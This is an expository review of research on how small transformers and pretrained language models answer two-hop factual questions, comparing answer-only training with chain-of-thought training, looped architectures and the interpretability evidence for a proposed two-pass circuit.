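# Out-of-distribution generalisation in transformers trained on chains of thought, and the circuits proposed to explain it

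## What training on reasoning steps and out-of-distribution testing mean

To complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model has to combine the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Texas, which the two facts share, is its bridge entity. In answer-only training, the model is shown the question followed by just "Austin". In chain-of-thought (CoT) training, it is shown the question followed by "Texas" and then "Austin", so that it learns to write the bridge entity before the answer. A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before its final answer.

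In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on invented facts, with and without written reasoning steps. Given enough training, both models answered new questions of the kind they were trained on. Only the CoT-trained model also answered questions that combined facts it had seen only separately in training. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to a two-stage mechanism inside the model, with one stage for each written step. How widely the result applies depends on what counts as a new question, and whether the mechanism explains it depends on what researchers can establish by inspecting the model.

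### How a transformer produces an answer

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one version of the Llama model (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). In the experiments on invented facts, each entity and each relation usually has its own token. The model turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the vectors and adds it to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at each token the residual stream. Its value at one token after one layer is a hidden state. The main model of Yao and colleagues had 8 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Gemma-3-4B, a fairly small pretrained model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers.

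Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens by reading from the residual stream of one token and writing to that of another. Information can only flow from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token comes from that distribution. To produce longer text, the software appends the new token to the input and runs the model again.

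The extra run is why writing a step can help. To output "Austin" immediately, a model must work out "Texas" in some middle layer and find the capital in the layers above it. By then, it can't use whatever it stores about Texas in lower layers. If the model writes "Texas" first, the word re-enters at the bottom layer as an ordinary input token, and the model can use all its layers for the second lookup.

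### Training on steps is not prompting for them

CoT prompting asks an already trained model for steps, for instance by adding "Think step by step" to the question, and leaves its weights alone. CoT training changes the weights. Write a two-hop fact as (e₁, r₁, r₂, e₃), with e₂ for the bridge entity, M for the model's prediction and L for the penalty on a wrong prediction. The two training objectives in Yao and colleagues are then:

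- answer-only: L(e₃, M(e₁, r₁, r₂))
- CoT: L(e₂, M(e₁, r₁, r₂)) + L(e₃, M(e₁, r₁, r₂, ê₂))

The hat on ê₂ marks the bridge entity that the model itself wrote. Many training set-ups use the correct e₂ instead, which is called teacher forcing. At test time the model has only its own ê₂, so if that entity is wrong, the second prediction is based on the wrong entity.

A pretrained model may not reach its answer through the steps it writes when prompted. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) prompted Gemma-3-4B to reason step by step and examined its hidden states before it wrote any reasoning. Among the questions the model went on to answer correctly, the final answer was already the top word somewhere in those states for about 90% of single-fact questions and about 40% of two-fact ones. For puzzles about putting objects in order, the figure was 5 to 7%, no higher than for a plausible wrong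 answer. The study did not edit the early answers to test whether the final answer depended on them. Even so, evidence about prompted steps is weak evidence about trained ones, and vice versa.

### The standard two-hop test

Most of the experiments on two-hop questions use a design from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. It starts from atomic facts, single stored facts of the form (entity, relation, entity), and divides them into an in-distribution (ID) group and an out-of-distribution (OOD) group. The model trains on all the atomic facts in both groups. It trains on two-hop facts only from the ID group, and only on some of those. Yao and colleagues illustrate the design with six atomic facts:

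| Fact | Group | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, capital of, France | ID atomic | training |
| France, located in, Europe | ID atomic | training |
| Berlin, capital of, Germany | ID atomic | training |
| Germany, located in, Europe | ID atomic | training |
| Lima, capital of, Peru | OOD atomic | training |
| Peru, has natural feature, Andes | OOD atomic | training |
| Paris → (France) → Europe | ID two-hop | training |
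| Berlin → (Germany) → Europe | ID two-hop | ID test |
| Lima → (Peru) → Andes | OOD two-hop | OOD test |

In the OOD test, the model has already seen both facts about Lima and Peru, but has never had to use either of them in a chain.

The ratio λ is the number of two-hop facts in training divided by the number of ID atomic facts. In the table it is 1/4. Wang and colleagues call it φ. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes the usual full-size version, which has 2,000 entities with 20 relations each, drawn from 200 relations. That makes 40,000 atomic facts, of which 5%, or 2,000, form the OOD group. At λ = 7.2, the value in the main comparison by Yao and colleagues, the model trains on about 274,000 two-hop facts. λ cannot go much above 19, because each of the 38,000 ID facts ends in an entity that begins only about 19 other ID facts.

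The six-fact example makes the OOD question seem more novel than it would be in the full dataset. "Has natural feature" occurs nowhere in the ID group, so the pair of relations in the Lima question is new as well. Yao and colleagues describe their OOD questions in general this way, as relation pairs that the ID two-hop facts lack. But their procedure splits facts, not relations, so the same pair can occur in both groups. There are only 40,000 ordered pairs of 200 relations, so with a random split the 274,000 training chains would cover each pair about seven times on average. For nearly every OOD question, the model would have seen the same two relations chained before with other entities. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), which uses a similar split, states that the two groups share their entities and relations. Success on the OOD test therefore means applying a familiar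 kind of chain to facts that were never chained in training, which is useful but less than composing relations in a wholly new way.

A question can also mix the groups. If the fact that Peru is in South America were in the ID group, the question "Which continent is Lima's country in?" would take its first hop from the OOD group and its second from the ID group. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, label such questions OI and the reverse IO. They label questions II if both hops come from the ID group and OO if both come from the OOD group. The OOD test in the table uses OO questions.

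When the facts are invented, the experimenter has a complete record of which ones the model has seen in a chain. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, instead used prompts about real facts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", with Stevie Wonder as the bridge entity. With a pretrained model, it is hard to rule out that some web page in the training data stated the answer directly. Experiments with invented facts are further from practice, though, and a result from an 8-layer model and 2,000 made-up entities at best suggests a hypothesis about a large pretrained model.

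### The different things that "out of distribution" covers

OOD only means that the test cases differ from the training data in some way. In work on reasoning steps the difference can be any of these:

- New combinations of known parts, as in the Lima question. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) the parts are operations such as reversing and rotating. Models that had met one of the operations only in single-step examples still combined it with others in nine-step tests, provided they had trained on written steps.
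- New elements, such as a letter or a symbol that never occurred in training. This is a fair test only where a general rule applies. No amount of reasoning skill yields the capital of a country that the model has never met.
- Longer chains. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), the training examples needed at most four steps and the test examples up to eleven. The model coped, after learning by reinforcement learning, that is, from rewards for correct final answers.
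- New formats, where only the wording or layout changes. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, uses "OOD" for the move from a template like "The opposite of X is" to one like "antonym(X) =".
- New patterns in the prompt. Here the prompt contains worked examples of a task, and the examples differ from those in training. Inferring a task from such examples with no change to the weights is in-context learning (ICL). Where later comparisons set ICL against CoT, the ICL examples show only inputs and final answers.

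A result for one kind of shift does not automatically carry over to another. Yao and colleagues' CoT-trained model did very well on new two-hop combinations but could not directly answer three-hop questions. When they added three-hop facts to its training data, accuracy on three-hop questions rose above 90% for both ID and OOD facts. Results also vary within one kind of shift. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, models trained on three-step chains, or on a mixture of three and five steps, did well on longer chains. The tasks differ, so the two findings need not conflict, but "generalises to longer chains" is hard to interpret without knowing the task and the training lengths.

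### Shortcuts, grokking and circuits

Both of the ID chains in the table end in Europe, so a model that had learned only to answer "Europe" to every two-hop question would pass the ID test and fail on Lima. Such a rule is called a shortcut because it fits the training data without performing the intended computation, and it fails when the data shift. Real models show signs of using shortcuts. When Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B for the capital of the country containing a given city, the capital appeared in the hidden states no later than the country in 77% of cases, as we would expect if the model had memorised the link from city to capital and skipped the country.

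A model that has learned a shortcut or memorised its training data can also switch to the intended rule late in training. Wang and colleagues trained a model on answers only. After about 14,000 steps it got over 99% of its training facts right, but it had never got more than 9.2% of the ID test questions right. After roughly fifty times as many steps, its ID score was nearly perfect. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. It makes an early failure hard to interpret, since the model may only need more training.

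A circuit is a set of hidden states and connections that someone has shown, by intervening on them, to carry out a particular computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a made-up example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the two words together raises the score of "Prize". The head and the neuron form the circuit. The definition requires intervention because a diagram of which states feed into which can be plausible and still be wrong.

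### Reading hidden states and changing them

The logit lens applies the model's final readout to a hidden state from an earlier layer and shows which word the model would produce if it stopped there. On the Dallas question and others like it, Zahedi and colleagues saw the state appear at the last token a few layers before its capital, which suggests that the model looks up the state first and then the capital. To test this, they replaced the "Texas" part of a hidden state with its counterpart for another state. At the last token, this edit produced the new state's capital in at most 8% of cases. At the "Dallas" token in layer 21, it did so in 92%, although the logit lens typically showed no state at that token until layer 22. The answer therefore depended mostly on state information that the lens typically missed, and little on the state it showed at the last token. The failed edits are not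 quite conclusive, since this type of edit generally works badly at the last token. On the Dallas question, though, the edit there did have an effect, because the model answered with the new state's name, "California", instead of its capital, "Sacramento".

Failing to find an answer with the logit lens doesn't reliably show that the model lacks it, either. Nadaf tested 72 combinations of task and model, adding a vector to the hidden state to steer the model towards a task. In 10 of them, the steering worked even though the logit lens almost never found the correct answer at any layer. A more powerful trained decoder recovered the information in five of those 10. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also documents a bias in the logit lens, which favours some vocabulary items over others until the very end of the network.

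Causal tracing, also called activation patching, tests directly whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. In the version Wang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues use, the experimenter runs the model on a normal input, runs it again with one token changed, then repeats the normal run with a single hidden state pasted in from the changed one. If the output changes, that state matters. Zahedi and colleagues did this with the Dallas question and the same question about Oakland. Pasting in the state at the city token changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25 on, while the pattern at the last token was the reverse. This shows where the model holds the information that distinguishes Dallas from Oakland, and roughly at which layer that information moves.

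The experiment does not establish how the model determines that the question is about capitals. Both prompts ask for one, so the parts that handle the word "capital" are in the same state in both runs, and pasting them changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a result holds only for the prompts tested, and that the direction of the paste matters. If the experimenter gives the model a random prompt and pastes in the neuron's output from "Nobel Peace", the model again predicts "Prize". That output is therefore sufficient, but the test misses the attention head, which the intact circuit depends on. Some models also have backup components that take over when the usual one is disturbed, which makes the usual one look less important than it is. Yao and colleagues drop a state from their circuit diagram if changing it leaves the top word unchanged, so the evidence that the remaining states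 matter is stronger than the evidence that the others play no part.

### Wrong steps in training and wrong examples in a prompt

Training noise means wrong reasoning steps in the training data. Yao and colleagues corrupted a share ξ of their two-hop training examples by replacing either the answer alone or both the bridge entity and the answer with random entities. "Paris: France, Europe" might become "Paris: France, Berlin" in the first case and "Paris: Peru, Berlin" in the second. Prompt noise means distorted or wrong worked examples in the prompt of a trained model. It doesn't change the weights, so it affects only the answers given under that prompt. A model could learn well from flawed data and still answer wrongly because of one bad example in a prompt, so the two kinds of robustness need separate evidence.

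## Two-hop questions learned without written steps

The case for CoT training depends on a comparison with models that learn two-hop questions from final answers alone. Wang and colleagues trained such a model in 2024 as a baseline. It grokked the ID questions but never learned to answer the OOD ones, even after 2 million training steps. Later researchers traced the failure to the second hop and found several ways to fix it, all more complicated than writing down the bridge entity.

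### Why success comes late and stops at the ID group

Wang and colleagues used causal tracing to track how the model changed during its late improvement. At first, replacing the hidden state that held the bridge entity had very little effect on the answer, so the model had probably memorised each two-hop fact whole. Later the effect became strong, by which time the model was finding the bridge entity in its lower layers and using it in the upper layers to look up the answer.

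Wang and colleagues explain the switch by how many facts each method has to store. In the full-size dataset with λ = 7.2, memorising means storing about 314,000 facts. Chaining means storing at most 78,000, made up of the atomic facts in the lower layers and a second copy in the upper layers of those that serve as second hops. In the long run, weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours the method that stores fewer facts. Consistent with this explanation, the model generalised sooner when they strengthened the weight decay or raised λ. At λ = 18 it reached 96.7% on the ID test before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding data at the same λ did not make it generalise sooner.

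This also explains the OOD failure. In the earlier example, the fact that Peru has the Andes never serves as a second hop in training, so a copy of it in the upper layers would not improve the model's training score. Wang and colleagues checked the hidden states on OOD questions and found the bridge entity where it should be. The model therefore gets from Lima to Peru but can't complete the second hop, because the upper layers don't contain the fact about Peru.

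### Only the second hop has to be familiar

If that is right, an OOD fact should still work as a first hop. Wang and colleagues could not have observed this, because both hops of their OOD questions came from the OOD group. Zhang and colleagues tested all four combinations of in-distribution and OOD hops. They trained the same kind of model, an 8-layer GPT-2-style transformer, on the same kind of data, with λ = 7.2, for 3.5 million steps. Accuracy on II questions became perfect. Accuracy on OI questions, where only the first hop comes from the OOD group, rose later and passed 80%. Accuracy on IO and OO questions, where the second hop comes from the OOD group, stayed near zero.

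Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) had found the same pattern in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* They also picked some ID facts and removed every training question that used them as a second hop, while keeping questions that used them as a first hop. The model then failed on test questions that needed those facts as the second hop, and did as well as before on everything else. So the model must have practised a particular fact as a second hop to use it there, even if the fact is in the ID group and the model has used it as a first hop. This makes the OI result less impressive than it sounds, because the model has already practised the step after the bridge entity.

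### From the bridge entity to the answer

Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to track, layer by layer, how a model answers a two-hop question such as "Paris, capital of, located in", whose answer is Europe. At the "capital of" token, the probability of France rises through the lower layers and is high by layer 5. At the "located in" token, the probability of the relation itself falls after layer 5 and the probability of Europe begins to rise. The model therefore moves from the first hop to the second at about layer 5.

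Being able to read the bridge entity from a model's states doesn't show that the model can use it. Ye and colleagues could read it in 92% of ID cases at a stage when their model had memorised the training questions but could answer hardly any new ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a patching test. Suppose another fact is that Lyon is a city in France. They would take the layer-5 state from this fact and paste it into the Paris question, replacing the original state for France. If the model represents France the same way in both contexts, it should still answer Europe.

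Early in training, the patched model usually got the answer wrong. States from ID facts began to work at about the time accuracy on II questions rose, and states from OOD facts began to work later, as accuracy on OI questions rose. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model did depend on it. The shared representation is a natural explanation for the generalisation, because once "Lima" produces the same internal Peru as other facts do, the model can continue from it as usual. The matching curves don't prove that this is the cause.

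When the model answers the atomic question "Peru, has natural feature", its lower layers retrieve Andes and its upper layers only have to pass it to the output. In the second hop of the two-hop question, the upper layers receive Peru and have to retrieve Andes. Training on the atomic fact does not train the upper layers to do this.

Zhang and colleagues tested this account in two ways. First, they fitted a linear map from the layer-5 state at the last relation token to the final state at the same token. The fit was nearly perfect for atomic facts, as we would expect if the upper layers only convert a finished answer into output form, but clearly worse for two-hop questions. Second, they blocked attention, three layers at a time. For atomic facts, blocking attention from the relation token to the entity token mattered in the lower layers and had only a minor effect in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop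 questions, blocking attention from the last relation token to the token that held the bridge entity hardly mattered in the lower layers, but in layers 6 to 8 it reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The blocking result is better evidence than the linear fit because it shows what the model needs, not just what its states look like.

### Giving the upper layers the right practice

If the upper layers lack practice, training them directly should help. Zhang and colleagues took the finished model and trained layers 6 to 8 on the OOD atomic facts, feeding them in as layer-5 hidden states instead of tokens. They alternated this with ordinary training to preserve the model's existing skills, and added no new two-hop questions. After 7,750 further steps, about 0.2% of the original training, accuracy had risen substantially on both IO and OO questions. This supports the explanation that the upper layers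 lacked practice, but the method is awkward to use because someone has to know at which layer the first hop ends, and every fact has to be trained separately in the upper layers.

A cruder version fixed one hop at the expense of the other. The researchers fed the upper half of the network token embeddings, the vectors that normally represent words at the input to the bottom layer. IO accuracy rose to nearly 100%, but OO accuracy reached only about 4%, and OI accuracy fell from over 80% to about 6%. When they instead taught the atomic facts to the two halves separately, OI accuracy recovered to 25% and OO accuracy rose to 15%.

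Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got a better result by changing only the training data. They repeated each atomic fact, such as "Peru, has natural feature", with a placeholder token in front, which moved the relation to the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. On a small, dense dataset of 200 entities and 20 relations, a standard GPT-2-style model then answered every OOD question correctly. This worked only if both the ID and OOD facts appeared in the new format and the ID two-hop questions stayed in the training data. On the usual 2,000-entity dataset, the model improved much more slowly and had not reached full accuracy when training ended. The standard architecture therefore does not rule out OOD composition, but it is not yet known whether the method works at scale.

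### Looped models

The alternative is to change the architecture so that the second lookup can use the same stored facts as the first. A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once, feeding the output of one pass into the next. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights between layers improved OOD accuracy. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers of their model the same weights as the bottom four, and also tried a Llama-style architecture and real facts from Wikidata:

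| Model and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2-style, invented facts | about 100% | over 80% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Looped GPT-2-style, invented facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Looped Llama-style, invented facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| Looped GPT-2-style, Wikidata facts | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Looped Llama-style, Wikidata facts | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

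The figures vary. Elsewhere in the same paper, the looped model scores about 80% on OI and 60% on OO questions, and deeper looped models do better than shallow ones. Even 84% is below the nearly 100% that CoT training achieves on OO questions from the same kind of dataset. The Wikidata result also comes from an unusually favourable sample. Zhang and colleagues chose a densely connected part of the graph, with 7.2 two-hop training facts for every ID atomic fact. The ratio is about 0.5 in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a more typical collection of real questions.

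*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of reusing layers from the effect of having more of them. On the 2,000-entity dataset, a model that ran one four-layer block twice learned to answer OOD questions, while a standard 8-layer model with the same amount of computation stayed at zero accuracy on them. The model with reused layers learned the OOD questions last, after its accuracy on ID questions was almost perfect.

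Reusing the layers makes the stored facts available, but the model may still be unable to look them up. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, used a harder test with two separate sets of 500 entities and took two-hop training questions from only one of them. Their plain looped model answered 71.1% of the ID questions correctly and 8.3% of the OOD ones, even though after the first pass it gave the correct bridge entity a probability of essentially 1 on both. The problem was that the hidden state only weakly resembled the bridge entity's token embedding, with a similarity of 0.27 for OOD questions on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When Fu and colleagues mixed the embedding of the top predicted token into the hidden state between the two passes, in roughly equal parts and without further training, both ID and OOD accuracy approached 100%.

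That edit has much the same effect inside the network as writing out a step, since both feed the bridge entity back as a clean token embedding. Fu and colleagues built the mixing into an architecture, also called DiscoLoop, and report near-perfect accuracy.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, caution that most of these experiments train the model to predict only the last token of each fact, whereas language models learn to predict every token. They wrote the facts as short sentences, with two two-hop sentences per ID atomic fact, and tried both kinds of training. A standard model, a plain looped model and DiscoLoop all stayed at or below 1.2% on OOD questions either way. Zhang and Chen then designed looped models that pass the bridge entity on as a token embedding in a separate slot. Two of the three variants were almost perfect when trained to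 predict only the answers. When trained on every token, one of those two never got above 1%. The other reached an average peak of 78%, but its accuracy then declined in most runs, and the final levels ranged from 14% to 86%. During the decline, the model could still recall both atomic facts but got worse at the second hop.

Extra passes can also help models follow chains longer than those they were trained on, within limits. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained looped models on chains of up to 11 hops and could still read the right intermediate entities from the models on 14-hop questions. On much longer chains, the hidden states became unreliable, and the models seldom corrected a mistake, so one wrong entity caused errors in the hops that followed.

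### Adding new facts to a grokked model

All these models had every atomic fact in their training data from the start. A model that has learned to chain facts should also chain facts that it learns later. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) tests this on models with shared weights, which had already learned to answer OOD questions. The researchers fine-tuned them on 2,000 new atomic facts, 8,000 old ones, and the two-hop questions that the old ones support.

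When a new fact came first in a question, a model that had formed the circuit could often find the bridge entity and complete the second hop immediately. When the new fact came second, the model still found the bridge entity but failed to produce the answer. To do better, it needed either another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts. The standard model has the same asymmetry, which this architecture was meant to remove. Sharing weights evidently lets a model learn to use a fact as a second hop without direct practice, but the learning is slow.

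The same study casts doubt on grokking as a sign of understanding. In one variant, the researchers added training questions that used each OOD fact as a second hop but never as a first. Test accuracy rose late and steeply, as in ordinary grokking, but the logit lens did not show the correct bridge entity in the middle layers. When these models were later taught new facts, they memorised them but could not combine them with old ones. In another variant, every OOD fact appeared in both positions. Within 300,000 steps, that model found the bridge entity on all the OOD questions it answered correctly, while natural grokking took about a million steps. It also handled new facts as well as the naturally grokked model did. Longer training seems to make up for missing examples without adding any further ability.

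### Pretrained language models

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, looked for the same failure in much larger models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on invented facts such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with 30 paraphrases of each question. The training data also included worked two-hop questions about other invented people. The models did well on new two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

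Storing facts in the wrong order would not explain the chance-level accuracy. The model could not chain two facts if the first sat in a later layer than the second, but the order should be right by luck about half the time, giving accuracy near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order in Llama by training layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second, and accuracy stayed at chance. The account from the small models predicts this result, because the upper layers had learned about Hay from questions containing the word "Hay", not from a hidden state that the lower layers had worked out from "Russ's spouse". Balesni and colleagues suggest a similar mismatch between an entity as the output of one lookup and the same entity as the input to the next.

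They got a different result when only the first fact was new. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 such datasets, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written steps. It gave the real-world fact correctly about 65% of the time, so perfect chaining would have scored roughly 65%. The result fits the pattern in the small models, where a new fact can come first if the second hop is familiar, but nobody knows which facts Llama had already used as second hops in pretraining.

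Pretrained models also show signs of the layer problem. In a 2024 experiment cited by Venuto and Venuto, Biran and colleagues copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, giving the model a second chance to use it. This recovered the correct answer on up to 66% of questions that the model had got wrong.

At moderate sizes, scale helps only a little. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question whose answer took two hops. The prompt contained all the necessary facts, so the models did not have to recall any. The largest standard transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500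 tokens of unrelated text.

Frontier models do considerably better. In January 2026, Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested them on real facts in combinations that are unlikely to appear on any web page, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Always giving the commonest answer would score under 5%. These are the results without written reasoning:

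| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300 after the question. It carries no information about the answer, but it gives the model more tokens over which to compute. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because its reasoning mode cannot be switched off. Greenblatt suppressed it with a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

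Newer models have since been released, and they may score higher. The chance-level results of 2024 clearly do not describe what large models can do with facts from pretraining. But Greenblatt's results don't show that the models can chain any two facts they know, since the pretraining data may have used many of these facts as second hops. Accuracy also fell quickly as the number of hops grew, and every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

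## Two-hop questions learned with written steps and the two-stage circuit

Once a model has written the bridge entity, it can use all its layers again for the second hop. It could still fail on OOD questions, because it has never used the OOD facts in a chain. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Explicit CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that small models succeed on these questions anyway, and proposed a circuit to explain why. Yao and colleagues published a revised version at ICLR 2026 as *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*.

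### Faster learning, and success on the OOD questions

The data follow the standard recipe of Wang and colleagues, and the main model is the same as theirs, but the training target also includes the bridge entity.

At λ = 7.2, the CoT-trained model was nearly perfect on the ID test after about 4,000 training steps. With 512 examples per step, that is about six and a half passes through the training data. The answer-only model of Wang and colleagues needed around 700,000 steps to reach similar accuracy.

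OOD accuracy rose later, starting at about step 4,000 in a 4-layer model. The most precise final figures come from a 2-layer model that Yao and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps. Averaged over three runs, it answered 100.0% of the ID test questions and 99.4% of the OOD questions correctly. The recipe yields only about 2,000 OOD questions, so 99.4% means roughly a dozen mistakes. The answer-only model was still failing these questions after a hundred times as many steps.

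Some of the speed-up probably comes from the training targets. France is also the answer to the atomic question "Paris, capital of", and Europe is the answer to "France, located in", so the atomic facts already supply every answer in a two-hop example with written steps. Answer-only training instead adds about 274,000 new associations.

Yao and colleagues also measured the gradients, which determine how much each weight changes during training. In the 4-layer model, the gradients were larger in the first 4,000 steps, when ID accuracy was rising, than in the next few thousand, when OOD accuracy was rising. They connect this with earlier work in which training on detailed reasoning steps produced smaller gradients. But gradients usually shrink once a model fits its training data, so the measurement does little to explain how OOD generalisation arises.

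### How many two-hop examples and how many layers it takes

Yao and colleagues chose λ from 0.001, 0.9, 1.8, 3.6, 7.2 and 12.6. λ is also the average number of times an ID fact serves as a second hop in training. In answer-only training, a larger λ brings ID generalisation sooner. With written steps, they found that a smaller λ made OOD accuracy rise sooner, but if λ is too small, the model may not learn the rule at all. At 0.001, it sees only 38 two-hop examples.

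The two trends are compatible. An answer-only model needs a great many chains before memorising them becomes less efficient than composing. With written steps, the model needs chains mainly to learn what to write, and further chains leave less room in each batch for the atomic facts. A batch of 512 examples contains about three OOD atomic facts at λ = 7.2 and about fourteen at λ = 0.9. Accuracy might therefore rise faster at small λ only because the model sees the OOD facts more often per training step. Plotting accuracy against the number of times the model has seen each OOD fact would test this.

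Yao and colleagues relate the result to commercial fine-tuning services that need little data. This goes well beyond their experiment, in which the model always trains on every atomic fact it will need, however small λ is. A company adapting a language model to a new subject can't assume that its model has been trained on all the facts it will need.

Among models with 2, 4 and 8 layers, compared at λ = 3.6, 7.2 and 12.6, the deeper ones learned the same behaviour in fewer steps. Changing the number of entities while keeping λ fixed made no qualitative difference either. The 2-layer result helps in judging the circuit because it limits how much depth the explanation can require.

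### Whether the OOD questions contain new relation pairs

Yao and colleagues state that the OOD questions pair relations in new ways but, as explained earlier, splitting the facts does not separate their relations. The appendix on data generation describes no further step that would separate them.

The number of new pairs depends on λ. There are 40,000 ordered pairs of relations and 38,000λ training chains, so each pair occurs about 0.95λ times on average. If the chains are spread randomly over the pairs, the chance that a given pair never occurs is roughly e^(−0.95λ).

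| λ | Two-hop training examples | Relation pairs expected to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 38 | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 34,200 | 43% |
| 1.8 | 68,400 | 18% |
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 3% |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 0.1% |
| 12.6 | 478,800 | close to 0% |

In the main comparison, where λ = 7.2, we should expect only two or three of the roughly 2,000 OOD questions to contain a new pair.

Unseen compositional patterns, to which Yao and colleagues attribute the failure of answer-only training, can't explain why an answer-only model passes the ID test but fails the OOD one. The split ignores relations, so new pairs of relations should be about as common among the ID test questions as among the OOD ones, whatever the value of λ. The explanation from the answer-only experiments, that the upper layers were never trained to use the OOD facts as second hops, doesn't have this problem.

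The runs with small λ come closer to testing unseen pairs. At λ = 0.9, about 43% of the OOD questions should contain an unseen pair, so a final accuracy well above 57% would mean that the model can handle at least some of them. Scoring questions with seen and unseen pairs separately would be a better test. If the proposed circuit is right, the two accuracies should be similar, because neither pass has to combine the two relations.

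### The two passes

Yao and colleagues used the logit lens and causal tracing on the 8-layer model after it had learned to answer OOD questions. Applied to the Lima example, their circuit works like this:

- In the first pass, the input is "Lima, capital of, has natural feature". The lower layers find Peru and store it at the last token. The upper layers carry it to the output, and the model writes "Peru".
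- In the second pass, the input is "Lima, capital of, has natural feature, Peru". The model uses the last two tokens, ignores "Lima" and "capital of", and produces "Andes" at the "Peru" token.

In the answer-only model, Wang and colleagues found the bridge entity at the first relation token, "capital of". When the model writes out its steps, the bridge entity has to reach the last token, because the model makes its prediction there.

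The first pass may require less computation than the diagram suggests. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden states at "Lima" and "capital of" are the same as when the model answers the atomic question "Lima, capital of". The model has learned that fact, so it already computes Peru at the "capital of" token. The last token could copy the result from there or repeat the lookup, and the circuit as drawn is compatible with either.

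In the proposed circuit, the model performs one hop in each of its two passes. It could instead have worked out Andes during the first pass and used the second only to output it. The finding is this division of work rather than the existence of two stages, since any model that writes two entities makes two passes.

### Which parts of the circuit rest on interventions

The labels in the diagram come from the logit lens, which gives Peru for the middle state of the first pass and Andes for the final state of the second. The connections come from causal tracing, with a state kept in the diagram only if changing it changes the top word.

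The interventions are therefore evidence that the answer depends on the written entity and the second relation, but they are weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on "Lima" or "capital of". Replacing "Lima" might lower the probability of Andes from 99% to 60%, and the state would still disappear from the diagram. Wang and colleagues graded each connection from 0 to 1 by the share of 300 examples in which the intervention changed the target, which better shows how consistent a connection is.

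The rule also counts any change of the top word as a success, but an intervention that merely disrupts the model could remove "Andes" from the top too. If the model looks up whatever entity it finds written, pasting in a state from a run with "Nepal" in place of "Peru" should produce "Himalayas". Checking for that specific answer would help distinguish a lookup from a disruption.

Yao and colleagues' account of the upper layers in the first pass is more of an interpretation. They think these layers pass Peru along through the residual stream, which is plausible because a vector there persists unless later layers overwrite it. But the lens would also show Peru at every later layer if those layers strengthened the signal or suppressed competing entities. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to remove what the upper layers add and check whether the model still writes "Peru".

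### Layers 3 and 5

In the first pass, the CoT-trained model finds the bridge entity at layer 3 on ID test questions and at layer 5 on OOD questions. The answer-only model finds it at layer 5. Yao and colleagues conclude that CoT training makes models resolve intermediate results earlier, which leaves the deeper layers free for later reasoning steps.

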